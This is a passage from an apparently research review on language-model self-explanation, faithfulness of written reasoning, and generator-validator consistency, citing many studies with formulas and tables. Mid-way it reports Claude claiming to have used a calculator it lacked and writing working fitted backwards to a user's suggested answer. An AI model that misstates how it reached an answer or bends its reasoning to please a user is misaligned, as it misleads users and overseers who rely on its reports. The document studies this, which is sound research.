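Those visible examples make success harder to interpret than failure. GPT-4 could work out a rule from the labelled strings, as an outside observer would, without knowing how it had labelled them itself. Sherburn and colleagues add that a correct explanation may just be the most likely continuation of the text. They therefore treat a high score as necessary but not sufficient for faithful self-explanation.

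Newer models have not closed the gap on more complicated rules. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, tested six models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash, in a text game where a hero needs the right weapon to defeat a guardian. In one task the guardian's class determines the weapon's size and its role determines the colour. The model reads accounts of earlier fights, then has to play the game and, separately, describe the rule. Because a player could succeed by trying every weapon, the researchers multiply the success rate by an efficiency score:

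efficiency = (N / t − 1) / (N − 1)

N is the number of attempts it would take to try everything, and t is the number the player needed. With nine possible weapons, success on the first attempt scores 1, on the third 0.25, and on the ninth 0.

Models that described the rules better also tended to play better, with a rank correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.85 for the seven human participants. But some models, most visibly Gemini, played fairly well on tasks where their descriptions scored close to zero, and did better than people who missed the rule. In at least one task, models succeeded more often when copying a weapon from the accounts was more likely to give the right one. A model that copies has no rule to report, so in such cases a poor description doesn't show a lack of self-knowledge.

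### Rules that models could state

In some experiments, models did state what they had learned, even with no examples in the prompt. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between well-known cities and a city given a code name, such as "City 50337". One example gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km. A single distance only places the city somewhere on a large circle, but many together identify it as Paris. The researchers left out all known cities within 2,000 km so that the model couldn't rely on a close neighbour. When asked which city the code name stood for, the model was right 56% of the time on average across five cities. It could also answer questions about the city's country and food.

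The same study trained GPT-3.5 on inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions with meaningless names. From examples such as f(19) = 6, the model had to learn that f divides by 3 and rounds down. It wrote correct definitions for most of the simple functions but struggled with two-step ones such as 3x + 2. To control for guessing, the researchers also counted how often the model gave a function's definition when they asked about a different function. The trained models beat this baseline, which would be 1 in 19 for a model that picked one of the 19 definitions at random. This control is stricter than comparing against an untrained model, which often refuses to answer and so is easy to beat.

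Success varied even among very similar rules. The model defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no ability to define x + 5. It often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, as if it had learned that the function adds a small number but could not specify which. Treutlein and colleagues could not explain the difference and warn that results for single functions are noisy. Yet in a separate run, the models could define functions with much larger constants, such as x + 883.

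GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 learned about biased coins from the results of individual flips. For a coin that should land heads 80% of the time, the models predicted heads more than 90% of the time. A model asked for the coin's probability of heads could therefore answer 0.8, which describes the coin correctly, or a figure above 0.9, which describes its own predictions correctly. When the researchers rescored the free-form answers against the models' own predictions, GPT-3.5 did worse and GPT-4 did better, so it remains unclear whether the models were reporting the coin's bias or their own behavior.

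Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested reports about the model's behaviour more directly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, with Macbeth buying a condo and Thor a refrigerator. Each character gave a random weight between −100 and 100 to five attributes, and preferred the option with the higher total:

score = sum of (weight × attribute value)

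With just two attributes, each scaled from 0 to 1, Macbeth might give floor area a weight of −60 and ceiling height a weight of 90. A condo with an area of 1 and a height of 0.2 would score −60 + 18 = −42, while one with an area of 0.5 and a height of 0.6 would score −30 + 54 = 24, so he would choose the second. The models received 50 such choices per character but not the weights.

The researchers then estimated the weights that each model actually used from 50 new choices per character. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o's reports therefore account for about 29% of the variation in its weights, which makes them informative but rough. The models could hardly have done this well by guessing common preferences, because a character was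 as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The untrained models' reports correlated with these weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. Further training on accurate reports raised the trained models' correlations to about 0.75.

It is unclear whether this is introspection. The models never saw their own choices when they reported the weights, so they can't have inferred the weights from those choices. But Plunkett and colleagues note that training on choices may also have taught the models to give the matching descriptions without looking inward. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept the controls against guessing and stress the same alternative. A model may have stored the fact that Macbeth likes high ceilings and repeat it without monitoring how it makes a decision.

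### What makes a rule easy to state?

Models may be able to state a hidden rule if it matches a concept they already have. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked inside Gemma 3 12B after training it on several tasks of this kind, including the hidden cities and functions. They kept the original model fixed and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights. In many cases the adapter mostly just added the same list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations. When the researchers trained a steering vector directly, the model could state what it had learned roughly as well as with the adapter, or better.

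Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector pushes the activations towards a concept that the model already uses for many purposes. If a meaningless name comes to stand for "divide by 3", the model can use everything it knows about dividing by 3, including how to put it in words. The same would hold for broad tendencies. Betley and colleagues had earlier found that models that learned to take risks described themselves as risk-seeking. When Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to prefer safe options, "cautious" was among the top ten words that the resulting vector made more likely.

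*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the steering-vector result differently, as a sign that self-descriptions come partly from an introspective mechanism. In both interpretations, one internal change produces both the behaviour and the description. They differ on whether the model must detect that change to describe it, and the experiment doesn't show that it must.

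To explain the hidden subtraction, a model has to report two lookups, a subtraction and a third lookup in the right order, rather than a single concept of this kind. The condo experiment has many weights, but each resembles an ordinary fact about a character. A commenter on the February study similarly argued that a model that learns to choose risky lotteries can conclude that it is a risk-taker, because such people are common, but hardly anyone is known for turning symbols into numbers and subtracting them. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though, since x + 5 is as familiar as x − 1.

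The size of the model and the length of training matter too. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on characters' preferences with open models from the Qwen3 family. Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report its new preferences accurately. Even then the reports came late. In a separate run with the 32B model, the team compared the model's choices and reports at two points in training:

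| Training steps | Correlation of choices with the target weights | Correlation of reports with the model's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

A researcher who stopped after 1,000 steps would have concluded that the model could follow its preferences but not state them. Both models in the February study had fewer than 32 billion parameters, so larger models may not fail in the same way.

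Atkinson and colleagues also removed the adapter layer by layer and found that, in the version that reported accurately, the preferences were present five or six layers earlier than in the other version. They suspect that the parts of the model that put information into words can only use what earlier layers supply. To test this, they trained a 14B model that had failed to report its preferences, changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports became markedly more accurate.

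In a further test, the team compared 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported their preferences. They measured how much each part of the adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but in the inaccurate ones it relied most on layer 49, where the information would arrive too late for reporting to use. On a scale where 1 means identical, the overlap between the patterns of contributions to choosing and reporting averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others.

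Similarly, in experiments by Wang and colleagues, Gemma's ability to describe the functions it had learned depended on how it was trained. It could hardly describe them when trained with an adapter on every layer, but it described them well when trained with an adapter on a single early layer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the smaller adapter is less prone to overfitting, that is, to learning details that help only on the training examples. This differs from the explanation about layers, but both may be true.

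These results suggest a way to find out why the February models failed. Researchers could repeat the subtraction task with a larger model, train it for longer and restrict the changes to its early layers. If the model then named the subtraction much more often than it had before training, the failure would have come from how the models learned the rule. If it didn't, the more likely obstacle would be the chain of steps, which no model had to describe in the successful experiments.

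## Working written out before the answer

After giving the answer, Claude 3.5 Haiku described how it had added 36 and 59, so the description could not have helped it reach 95. If a model writes out its working first, the answer can depend on that working. The procedure it states might then match the mechanism it uses, because the model would be carrying out the method by writing it down.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's written working did match the attribution graph. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a problem that required the square root of 0.64, and both the working and the graph included the square root of 64 as an intermediate step.

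The team also asked Claude for the cosine of 23423, which it can't work out directly. Claude gave an answer and wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation. The researchers call this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning that the speaker doesn't care whether the claim is true. They add that the graph is incomplete and that Claude may have done more than guess blindly. For example, it could have favoured values near 1 and −1, which are the most common cosines.

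In another version, Claude had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The written working goes from the cosine to the answer, but the graph showed that the computation went backwards, with features for 4 and for dividing by 5 leading to 0.8. When the team suppressed these features, Claude moved away from 0.8.

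The researchers then varied the answer that the user suggested. Claude's working on the cosine problem changed each time to end at the suggested answer. On the square-root problem, Claude found that the root of 64 was 8 whatever the user suggested. Repeating this test requires no access to the model's internals. The graphs cover only a few chosen prompts, and the team had a clear idea of what to look for. Still, they show that the same model can write working that guides its answer and working that it has fitted to an answer.

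### Carries in Olmo 3

Addition allows a more systematic test, because the correct carry in every column is known. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for carries both in the activations and in the written working of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The developers of this open model released a saved version from each of three stages of its later training:

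- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses
- preference training, in which it learns to favour responses that a judge prefers
- reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that can be checked automatically

Dalton asked each version to add two numbers of two, four or six digits. In one prompt, Dalton asked for only the answer, and in another for a step-by-step solution.

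| Version | Answer only | Working first |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 79.1% | 84.1% |
| Preference-trained | 83.3% | 80.8% |
| Final | 86.9% | 93.1% |

Only the final version's gain was statistically significant. The rows also cover different problems, because Dalton counted a problem only if the version finished both responses, and the final version often failed to stop writing on long sums. On the 290 problems that both the fine-tuned and final versions finished, written working added 2.4 points for the fine-tuned version and 6.2 for the final version, a difference that could be due to chance.

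#### Reading a carry and changing it

Probes detected carries about equally well before and after reinforcement learning, but not very well. Just before the response began, they identified the carry into a column with 71.1% accuracy in the fine-tuned version and 73.8% in the final one, compared with 57.3% for always guessing the more common value. Two thirds of the way through the written working, they scored 57.2% and 60.8%, little or no better than guessing.

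To find out whether the model uses this information, Dalton tried to change the carry and nothing else. Take these two sums:

2314 + 1462 = 3776

2318 + 1468 = 3786

The ones column produces a 6 in both sums, but only the second carries a 1 into the tens. If a researcher could move that carry into the first sum, the model should answer 3786. Any other change in the answer would not count as a success.

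Pushing the activations in the direction found by the probe had no more effect than pushing them in random directions. Dalton then used a method that learns which part of an activation to swap between two problems. On 64 new pairs, the swap produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for the fine-tuned version and 12.5% for the final one, although the swapped part was about half of the activation. Activation patching, which replaced the activations of the eight tokens just before the column calculation, never produced the predicted answer in 64 pairs.

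These failures don't show that the model lacks an internal carry. Dalton suggests that the carry may be spread over several layers and positions, or stored in a form that these methods can't isolate. The working supplied to the model also stated the carry in words, and the learned swaps left those words in place, so the model may have read the old carry again from the text.

#### Giving one version another's working

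Dalton also supplied each version with working written by the others and then had it answer. All three versions were most accurate with working from the final version. A separate comparison of two versions on 100 easier sums included a condition with no working:

| Version that answers | No working | Fine-tuned version's working | Final version's working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 99% | 89% | 96% |
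| Final | 98% | 91% | 95% |

The final version's working therefore led to higher accuracy than the fine-tuned version's, but on these sums both versions did best with no working. Most of the sums had only two-digit numbers, which the models could add without writing anything down. Both versions responded to a given text in much the same way, so the later training seems to have changed what the model writes more than how it uses what it reads.

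The written working affects the answer. Both versions could solve ten problems without writing out any working, but the fine-tuned version had produced working for each that led to a wrong answer. When given this working, the fine-tuned version gave the same wrong answer all ten times, and the final version did so seven times.

However, this does not show that the models followed the steps. The finished working often contains the sum, so a model could copy it. Dalton does not establish whether the models calculate from the working, check an answer against it or just copy the result.

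Hiding part of the working gives a better idea of which parts the model needs. Dalton prevented the model from attending to a statement that applied a carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", while it wrote the rest of the solution. This was not much more disruptive than hiding a random statement, perhaps because the line before usually mentions the carry too. Hiding both lines reduced the final version's accuracy from 92.9% to 53.6%, while hiding a random pair reduced it to 78.6%. The model therefore seems to rely on the lines about carries. But hiding them also changed digits in other columns and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the damage was not limited to the carry.

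A model can rely on its written working without benefiting from it. The preference-trained version's predictions were also highly sensitive to statements about carries, but writing out its working did not make it more accurate.

#### When the answer is settled

If a model has already settled on an answer, the rest of its working may play no part in reaching it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes on two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. The probes could predict the final answer from the activations long before the text revealed it, especially on easy questions that mainly required recall. On these questions, using the probe to stop the model early saved up to 80% of the tokens at similar accuracy. It saved up to 30% on hard science questions, where the working looked more like genuine reasoning.

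Dalton's results suggest caution in interpreting early answers. On the 100 easier sums, the two versions scored 98 to 99% before any working, but only 17 to 22% when Dalton interrupted the working two thirds of the way through and required an answer. Unfinished working may lead the model to answer with a partial result, such as the digit it has just calculated. A probe may be able to detect an answer that the model would not give at that point.

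Written working can be faithful about the order of a model's steps without describing how the model performs each one. Even if a model follows the column addition it writes out, it still has to find the 15 in "7 + 8 = 15" within its forward passes, and may do so by recalling a memorized pair or by representing the numbers on a helix.

### Correct steps and a wrong answer

If a model always took its answer from the last line of its working, correct working would guarantee a correct answer. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, found that it doesn't. Their Novel Operator Test uses logical operators, some with invented names, and defines each one in the prompt. For example, "A BLIF B" is true only if A is true and B is false. A problem chains several operations together:

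(A BLIF B) BLIF C

If A is true, B is false and C is true, the bracket is true. The second step is then "true BLIF true", so the answer is false.

On problems with seven operations, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 31 wrong answers out of 450. In all 31, every written step was correct and the last step came out true, but Claude answered "False". When the researchers showed Claude the same working in a new conversation and asked for the value of the last step, it was right all 31 times.

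In a second set of 300 problems, Claude made 34 errors of the same kind, which all disappeared when the prompt made it look up each step explicitly in the operator's table. Rao and colleagues suggest that seven steps are just long enough to make it hard for the model to extract the answer, and that it then defaults to "False". But Claude's accuracy recovered at eight steps, and they can only guess that it switched to a more careful strategy. The prompts may also have contributed, because the ordinary one asked for only "True" or "False", while the lookup version gave Claude steps to fill in and a separate line for the final answer. GPT-4o and o3-mini made no mistakes on seven-step chains that, like these, repeated a single operator, though GPT-4o made some on seven-step chains that mixed several operators.

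Rao and colleagues describe the working as both correct and faithful. The working is correct about the task, but its steps end in "true", so they cannot fully explain why the model answered "False". Something the working doesn't mention must have influenced the answer.

The same study also tested GPT-4o on problems with two TARN operations, where TARN is true only if both inputs are false. GPT-4o usually answered almost at once and was right 33% of the time. When the researchers asked it to show its work, it got all 30 problems right. Olmo needed no working for two-digit sums, so a model may depend on what it writes much more on some tasks than on others.

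### What wrong answers reveal about the method

Mistakes can give clues about a model's method even when there is no working to read. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write just the answer. Many of the errors looked like slips in column addition:

- Misalignment, in which the model shifts one number sideways. For 555555 + 123456, it might add 5555550 and 123456 instead.
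- A close-carry error, in which the model carries from a column that adds up to only 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. Answering 39 to 10 + 19 is an example.

These two types covered 87.9% of the errors made by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

The models' carrying errors were concentrated in borderline cases, where the digits to the right just reach the next ten or just miss it. If the models were adding in columns and occasionally forgetting to carry, they should have done so after 7 + 8 as well as after 5 + 5. A method that estimates the size of a sum would have most trouble with borderline cases, because it has to decide which side of the ten the digits fall on. The errors may therefore come from something like Claude's rough pathway.

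GPT-5 was also more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three. Its tokens hold up to three digits, so numbers of other lengths end in a shorter token, which should make no difference when adding one column at a time.

Instructions to use a particular method can change the pattern of errors. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, proposed that small errors in attention build up over a long, repetitive task until the model writes a wrong token. From this they derived a formula for accuracy on numbers with *c* digits. It has two adjustable quantities: *r*, which reflects the amount of noise per token, and *q*, roughly the number of directions in which an error can go. If *q* is 2, the formula becomes

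accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

With *r* at 0.001, accuracy would be almost 100% for 10 digits, 67% for 30 and 24% for 60.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 followed such a curve on ordinary addition, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose and fell erratically as the numbers got longer. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for different lengths. They told the models to turn each number into a list of digits, process the digits by fixed rules and write down every intermediate result. They avoided the word "addition" so that they would not prompt a method the models had already learned. With these instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the curve as well.

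The researchers scored only the final sum, so they did not confirm that the model carried out each step. A curve with two adjustable quantities can also fit many patterns. But the errors should have stayed the same if the instructions had affected only the model's description of its method.

The right written method can also improve accuracy. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials when multiplying, so that 7869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9. Each digit then carries a label for its place, which may help the model attend to the right digits. With this method, Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

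### Teaching one written method

Training a model to write out a particular method may be less successful than asking for one. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, compared three methods of multiplication:

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Columns | 47 × 36, multiplied digit by digit with carries |
| Decomposition | 47 × 36 = 40 × 36 + 7 × 36 |
| Rounding | 49 × 51 = 50² − 1 |

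The researchers first tested which of three methods two Qwen3-VL models, with 30 and 235 billion parameters, were inclined to use. They gave each model a problem followed by an opening sentence for each method, and measured how probable each opening was under the model. In both models, the opening for decomposition was more probable than those for the other two methods, whether the problem appeared as text or as an image. For the larger model, however, a neutral opening that promised a step-by-step solution was more probable than any of the three. The researchers acknowledge that these probabilities don't directly reveal which method a model uses internally.

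The team then trained a separate adapter for each method on about 850 worked examples and tested every adapter on 144 new problems. The unmodified models solved roughly half of them. Across all three adapters, the smaller model corrected one wrong answer and got wrong 113 problems it had previously solved. For the larger model, the corresponding figures were 4 and 117.

Balter and colleagues infer that the models normally have a well-tuned way of choosing between methods, which the adapters disrupted. Their control experiment makes this less certain, because an adapter trained only on the general style of worked solutions, without any method-specific arithmetic, also did much more harm than good. The computer-generated examples may have damaged the models' arithmetic whatever method they contained. Training on correct solutions the models had written themselves would help separate the effect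 of the method from that of unfamiliar text.

In 313 of 432 comparisons for the smaller model and 291 for the larger, the adapters changed which method's description the model assigned the highest probability. Among the new errors, the researchers repeatedly found answers that left out one of the partial products, as if a model had split 47 × 36 into two parts and added only one.

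## Answering a question and checking the answer

Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes gave a wrong final answer after correct working, yet read the same working correctly in a new conversation. Models have also contradicted themselves on much easier problems. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" to "what is 7+8?" but "False" when asked whether 7+8=15 was true or false. The example comes from Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), who defined generator-validator consistency (GV-consistency) in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*.

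The simplest way to measure it would be to have a model answer many questions, ask it whether each answer is correct, and count how often it says yes. But a validator that always said "correct" would then score 100% without reading the answers. Li and colleagues prevent this by randomly varying which judgement counts as consistent. For arithmetic, they ask the generator for a correct answer in some cases and a deliberately incorrect one in others. Asked about 27 + 48, it might write 75 in the first case and 78 in the second. The validator should then call the first answer true and the second false. The score is

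GV-consistency = (number of pairs in which v = r) / (number of pairs)

*r* is 1 if the prompt is for a correct answer and −1 if it is for an incorrect one. *v* is 1 if the validator outputs "true" and −1 if it outputs "false". A validator that always outputs "true" now matches *r* only half the time, so it scores about 50%.

For some tasks, the researchers randomize the order of two options instead. If the generator has rewritten a sentence to be more humorous, the validator is given the original and the rewrite as options A and B and has to pick the funnier one. Since the rewrite is equally likely to be A or B, always choosing A also scores about 50%.

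The formula compares the validator's judgement with the instruction in the generator's prompt, not with whether the answer is correct. If the generator is told to add 27 and 48 correctly but outputs 85, the pair counts as inconsistent when the validator correctly rejects 85 and consistent when it wrongly approves it.

### Scores in 2023 and since

Li and colleagues tested three OpenAI models and Alpaca-30B, an open model. In the planning arithmetic task, the model has to change one number in an equation such as 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 to reach a new total. In the persona task, it has to stay true to a character's beliefs when the assignment conflicts with them, as when a gun-control advocate is asked to write in favour of gun rights.

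| | Arithmetic | Planning arithmetic | Persona | Trivia | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.7% | 66.0% | 79.6% | 89.6% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4 | 75.6% | 62.0% | 52.0% | 95.3% | 94.3% |
| text-davinci-003 | 84.4% | 60.0% | 68.0% | 86.9% | 85.7% |
| Alpaca-30B | 53.9% | 50.2% | 49.0% | 79.9% | 74.6% |

GPT-4 averaged 75.8%, slightly less than the 79.1% of the weaker GPT-3.5. GPT-4's scores ranged from 95.3% on trivia to 52.0% on the persona task, where guessing would do almost as well. Alpaca-30B averaged 61.5% on the same five tasks, or 59.9% when a sixth task, replying safely to harmful questions, is included. The OpenAI models have no score for the sixth task because they gave the same stock reply to every question.

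Newer models still contradict themselves. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with twelve different checks. The models nearly always stood by their own examples of a concept, accepting 94% of them. They did much worse when they had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then solve it. For example, a model might change "What is 3 + 5?" to "What is 3 + 15?" and leave the options at 8, 9 and 10. To compare checks with different numbers of options, the researchers adjust each score for guessing:

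adjusted score = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 on this check. With five options, chance is 20%, so this score means it chose "none of the above" about 30% of the time, even though it had answered the original questions correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71. These scores are based on few cases and have large margins of error, and badly rewritten questions may have caused some failures.

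The other checks are also less strict than those of Li and colleagues. In ten of the twelve, "yes" is always the consistent reply, even when it confirms that an example is invalid, so a model that always answered "yes" would score perfectly on all ten. The tested models clearly didn't do that, but Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their scores may reflect a tendency to agree as well as consistency.

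The researchers call their main finding the consistency dilemma. Models with higher consistency scores reproduced more of a set of clinician-confirmed medical mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy on medical exam questions. The pattern appeared only between models, since a given model's consistency on a concept such as epilepsy didn't predict how many mistakes it made about that concept. With no more than ten models to compare, many other differences between them could explain the result, including how readily they agree. Still, the result suggests that the most consistent model isn't necessarily the most reliable.

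### Training on pairs that agree

Li and colleagues also proposed a way to make models more consistent, which they call consistency fine-tuning. It needs questions but no answer key:

1. The model answers the questions as generator.
2. The same model judges the answers as validator.
3. The researchers discard every pair in which the judgement disagrees with what the generator was asked to produce.
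4. They fine-tune the original model on the remaining pairs, which makes both the answers and the judgements in them more probable.
5. The fine-tuned model produces new pairs, and the process starts again. More of the pairs now agree, so the next training set is larger.

The researchers trained Alpaca-30B for three rounds on only the pairs that agreed. Its average consistency rose from 65.1% to 85.9%, then 93.0% and finally 94.1%. The starting figure was higher than the earlier score of 59.9% mainly because the model could now write out some working in the two arithmetic tasks. Training on all the pairs left consistency at 63.4%, so the improvement came from the filtering.

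Training a model on some writing styles also made it more consistent in styles it was not trained on. In humorous writing, for example, average consistency rose from 65.9% to 87.1%.

#### What happened to accuracy

In the two arithmetic tasks, accuracy did not keep up with consistency in the later rounds.

| | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arithmetic** | | | | |
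| Consistency | 62.9% | 82.6% | 94.5% | 96.5% |
| Validator accuracy | 74.3% | 86.9% | 85.4% | 82.9% |
| Generator accuracy | 66.8% | 71.5% | 71.7% | 72.7% |
| **Planning arithmetic** | | | | |
| Consistency | 71.2% | 82.4% | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| Validator accuracy | 97.0% | 96.5% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Generator accuracy | 44.1% | 63.1% | 62.5% | 47.5% |

The first round made the model more consistent and, for the most part, more accurate. Between the first and third rounds, consistency in arithmetic rose by another 14 points while the validator's accuracy fell by 4. In planning arithmetic, the generator lost most of the accuracy it had gained. These later rounds are an example of masking, at least for those two roles. Comparing only the final model with the untrained one would not reveal it, because both accuracies were still higher than at the start.

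A rough calculation shows that as agreement in arithmetic rose, the generator's errors became harder to detect by asking the model to check them. Suppose the model gets 100 requests for a correct sum and 100 for an incorrect one, and that the accuracy and consistency figures apply equally to both. After round three, the generator gets about 27 of the first 100 wrong, but only 7 of the 200 pairs disagree, so the validator must approve at least 20 of the 27 wrong answers. After round one, there were about as many wrong answers but 35 disagreements, so the validator could have rejected every wrong answer.

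The fall in planning arithmetic is more puzzling, since the validator remained over 95% accurate. The prompts may explain it. The generator has to change exactly one number, but the validator only has to say whether the resulting equation is true. If the generator changed two numbers and produced a true equation, the validator would correctly approve it even though it broke the rules, and training would then reward the mistake. This is only a guess, because Li and colleagues don't report what the wrong answers looked like.

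#### The case for the training

The researchers believe consistency fine-tuning improved accuracy overall, and the averages support this. Across the six tasks, the generator's average score was 0.64 before training and 0.76, 0.77 and 0.74 after the three rounds. The validator's average was 0.80 before training, then 0.87, 0.88 and 0.88. Most of the improvement came in the first round, and the generator got slightly worse in the last one.

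Their explanation is that if the generator and validator tend to make different mistakes, an answer they agree on is more likely to be right. On trivia questions, the answers in consistent pairs scored 10% higher than those in inconsistent pairs. A model trained on the consistent pairs therefore learns from better answers than it usually gives. This works best when the generator and validator have different strengths. On trivia and style, the validator improved but the generator did no better than with training on unfiltered data, perhaps because the generator was already the stronger of the two.

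How well the filter works also depends on how good the model is to begin with. When the researchers trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of Alpaca on the style task, its consistency rose from 60.7% to 82.2%, but its rewrites became slightly worse. They suspect that too many of the consistent pairs were wrong.

The largest gain, a doubling of the generator's score on the persona task from 0.42 to 0.84, deserves some caution because GPT-4 did the grading, and its own consistency on that task was close to chance. GPT-4 may still have been a good judge, since the inconsistency could have come from its writing rather than its judging. The arithmetic scores don't have this problem because a program can check the answers.

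### Can a model check what it can't answer?

People often find it easier to recognize a right answer than to produce one. West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that this advantage is smaller in AI models or even reversed. They state the hypothesis as a comparison with people:

if g(human) = g(model), then u(human) − u(model) > ε

Here *g* measures how well a person or model produces answers to a task, *u* measures how well they understand such answers, and ε is a margin large enough to matter. A person who produces answers as well as the model should therefore understand them considerably better than the model does.

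In one of two tests of understanding, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to choose the right answer from several candidates. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of the two models beat humans at producing answers but did worse than humans at choosing them. GPT-4 was particularly weak when the wrong options were subtle. It picked the right summary of an article 100% of the time when the alternatives were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were close to the truth. People did well with both kinds of alternatives.

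In the other test, the models answered questions about text they had written. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years "sketching designs" for a house, and then said that the story mentioned only one design. The comparison with humans is partly an assumption, because the researchers didn't test people on this task and assumed they would do it almost perfectly.

West and colleagues suggest that models learn to write because training directly rewards reproducing text, while it rewards understanding only if that helps reproduce text. Lindsey and colleagues gave a similar explanation for Claude's claim that it carries digits when adding.

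The paradox can hold even if models are better at checking answers than at producing them. A model that answered 90% of questions correctly and checked 92% correctly would still fit the hypothesis if people who answered 90% correctly could check 99% correctly. The paradox is therefore compatible with more recent evidence that models often check facts better than they recall them.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models consistently learned to recognize a correct statement before they could produce the answer. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answer faded faster than their ability to recognize it.

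GPT 5.4 showed a similar gap for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score 50% of the time, but accepted correct scores 80% of the time and rejected incorrect ones 88% of the time. If two friends disagree about a score, one of them is right, and the model checks both claims, it would accept only the right one in about 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one in about 2%. More reasoning before the answer did little overall to improve either answering or checking.

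In such cases, a disagreement between generator and validator is often useful because the validator has caught a mistake. Training the two to agree could remove that safeguard if it made the validator agree with a weaker generator.

Checking whether a model accepts its own answer can also miss a problem with the validator. When Davidson and colleagues taught their models a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. They would have passed a test that asked them only about their own answers. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a weaker version of the effect with the weekly pop charts. They were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the position in question a week earlier or later.

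### Comparing every possible answer

Checking answers that the model would not normally give can reveal such contradictions. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) redefined the gap between generator and validator in terms of all the candidate answers to a question. In its tests, the small model Gemma-2-2B answered yes when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but was unlikely to complete "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal". For olives, "fruit" was its most likely completion, but it answered no when asked whether olives are fruit.

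For each candidate, the researchers calculate two scores from the probabilities the model assigns to its next token:

generator score = log(p / (1 − p))

validator score = log(P(yes) / P(no))

Here *p* is the probability that the generator starts its reply with the candidate. The measure of consistency is the correlation between the two scores across many candidates and questions. It is 1 if the validator score rises in exact proportion to the generator score, and about 0 if the scores are unrelated.

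RankAlign is also the name of their training method. It takes two question-answer pairs of which the generator clearly finds one more probable, and trains the validator to say "yes" more readily to that one. The penalty for each comparison is

loss = −log σ(u₁ − u₂)

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the log-probabilities of "yes" for the pair the generator prefers and for the other pair, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If *u*₁ is 0.3 below *u*₂, the loss is 0.85. If it is 2 above, the loss falls to 0.13. Training therefore pushes the validator to rank the answers as the generator does, whether or not the generator's ranking is right.

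Averaged over the models and tasks, the correlation rose by 31.8 points on a scale where 100 is perfect, more than with any other method the researchers tried. Consistency fine-tuning, which they adapted to work with fixed lists of answers, slightly lowered Gemma's correlation on the two word-meaning tasks. A model can evidently become more consistent about the answers it ranks highest without becoming more consistent about the rest.

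The improvement sometimes had a serious drawback. The table shows Gemma's results, with correlations on a scale up to 1. Each question scores 1 if the generator ranks the right answer first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The answer score is the average over all questions.

| Task | Correlation before | Correlation after | Answer score before | Answer score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a category (poodle, mammal) | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
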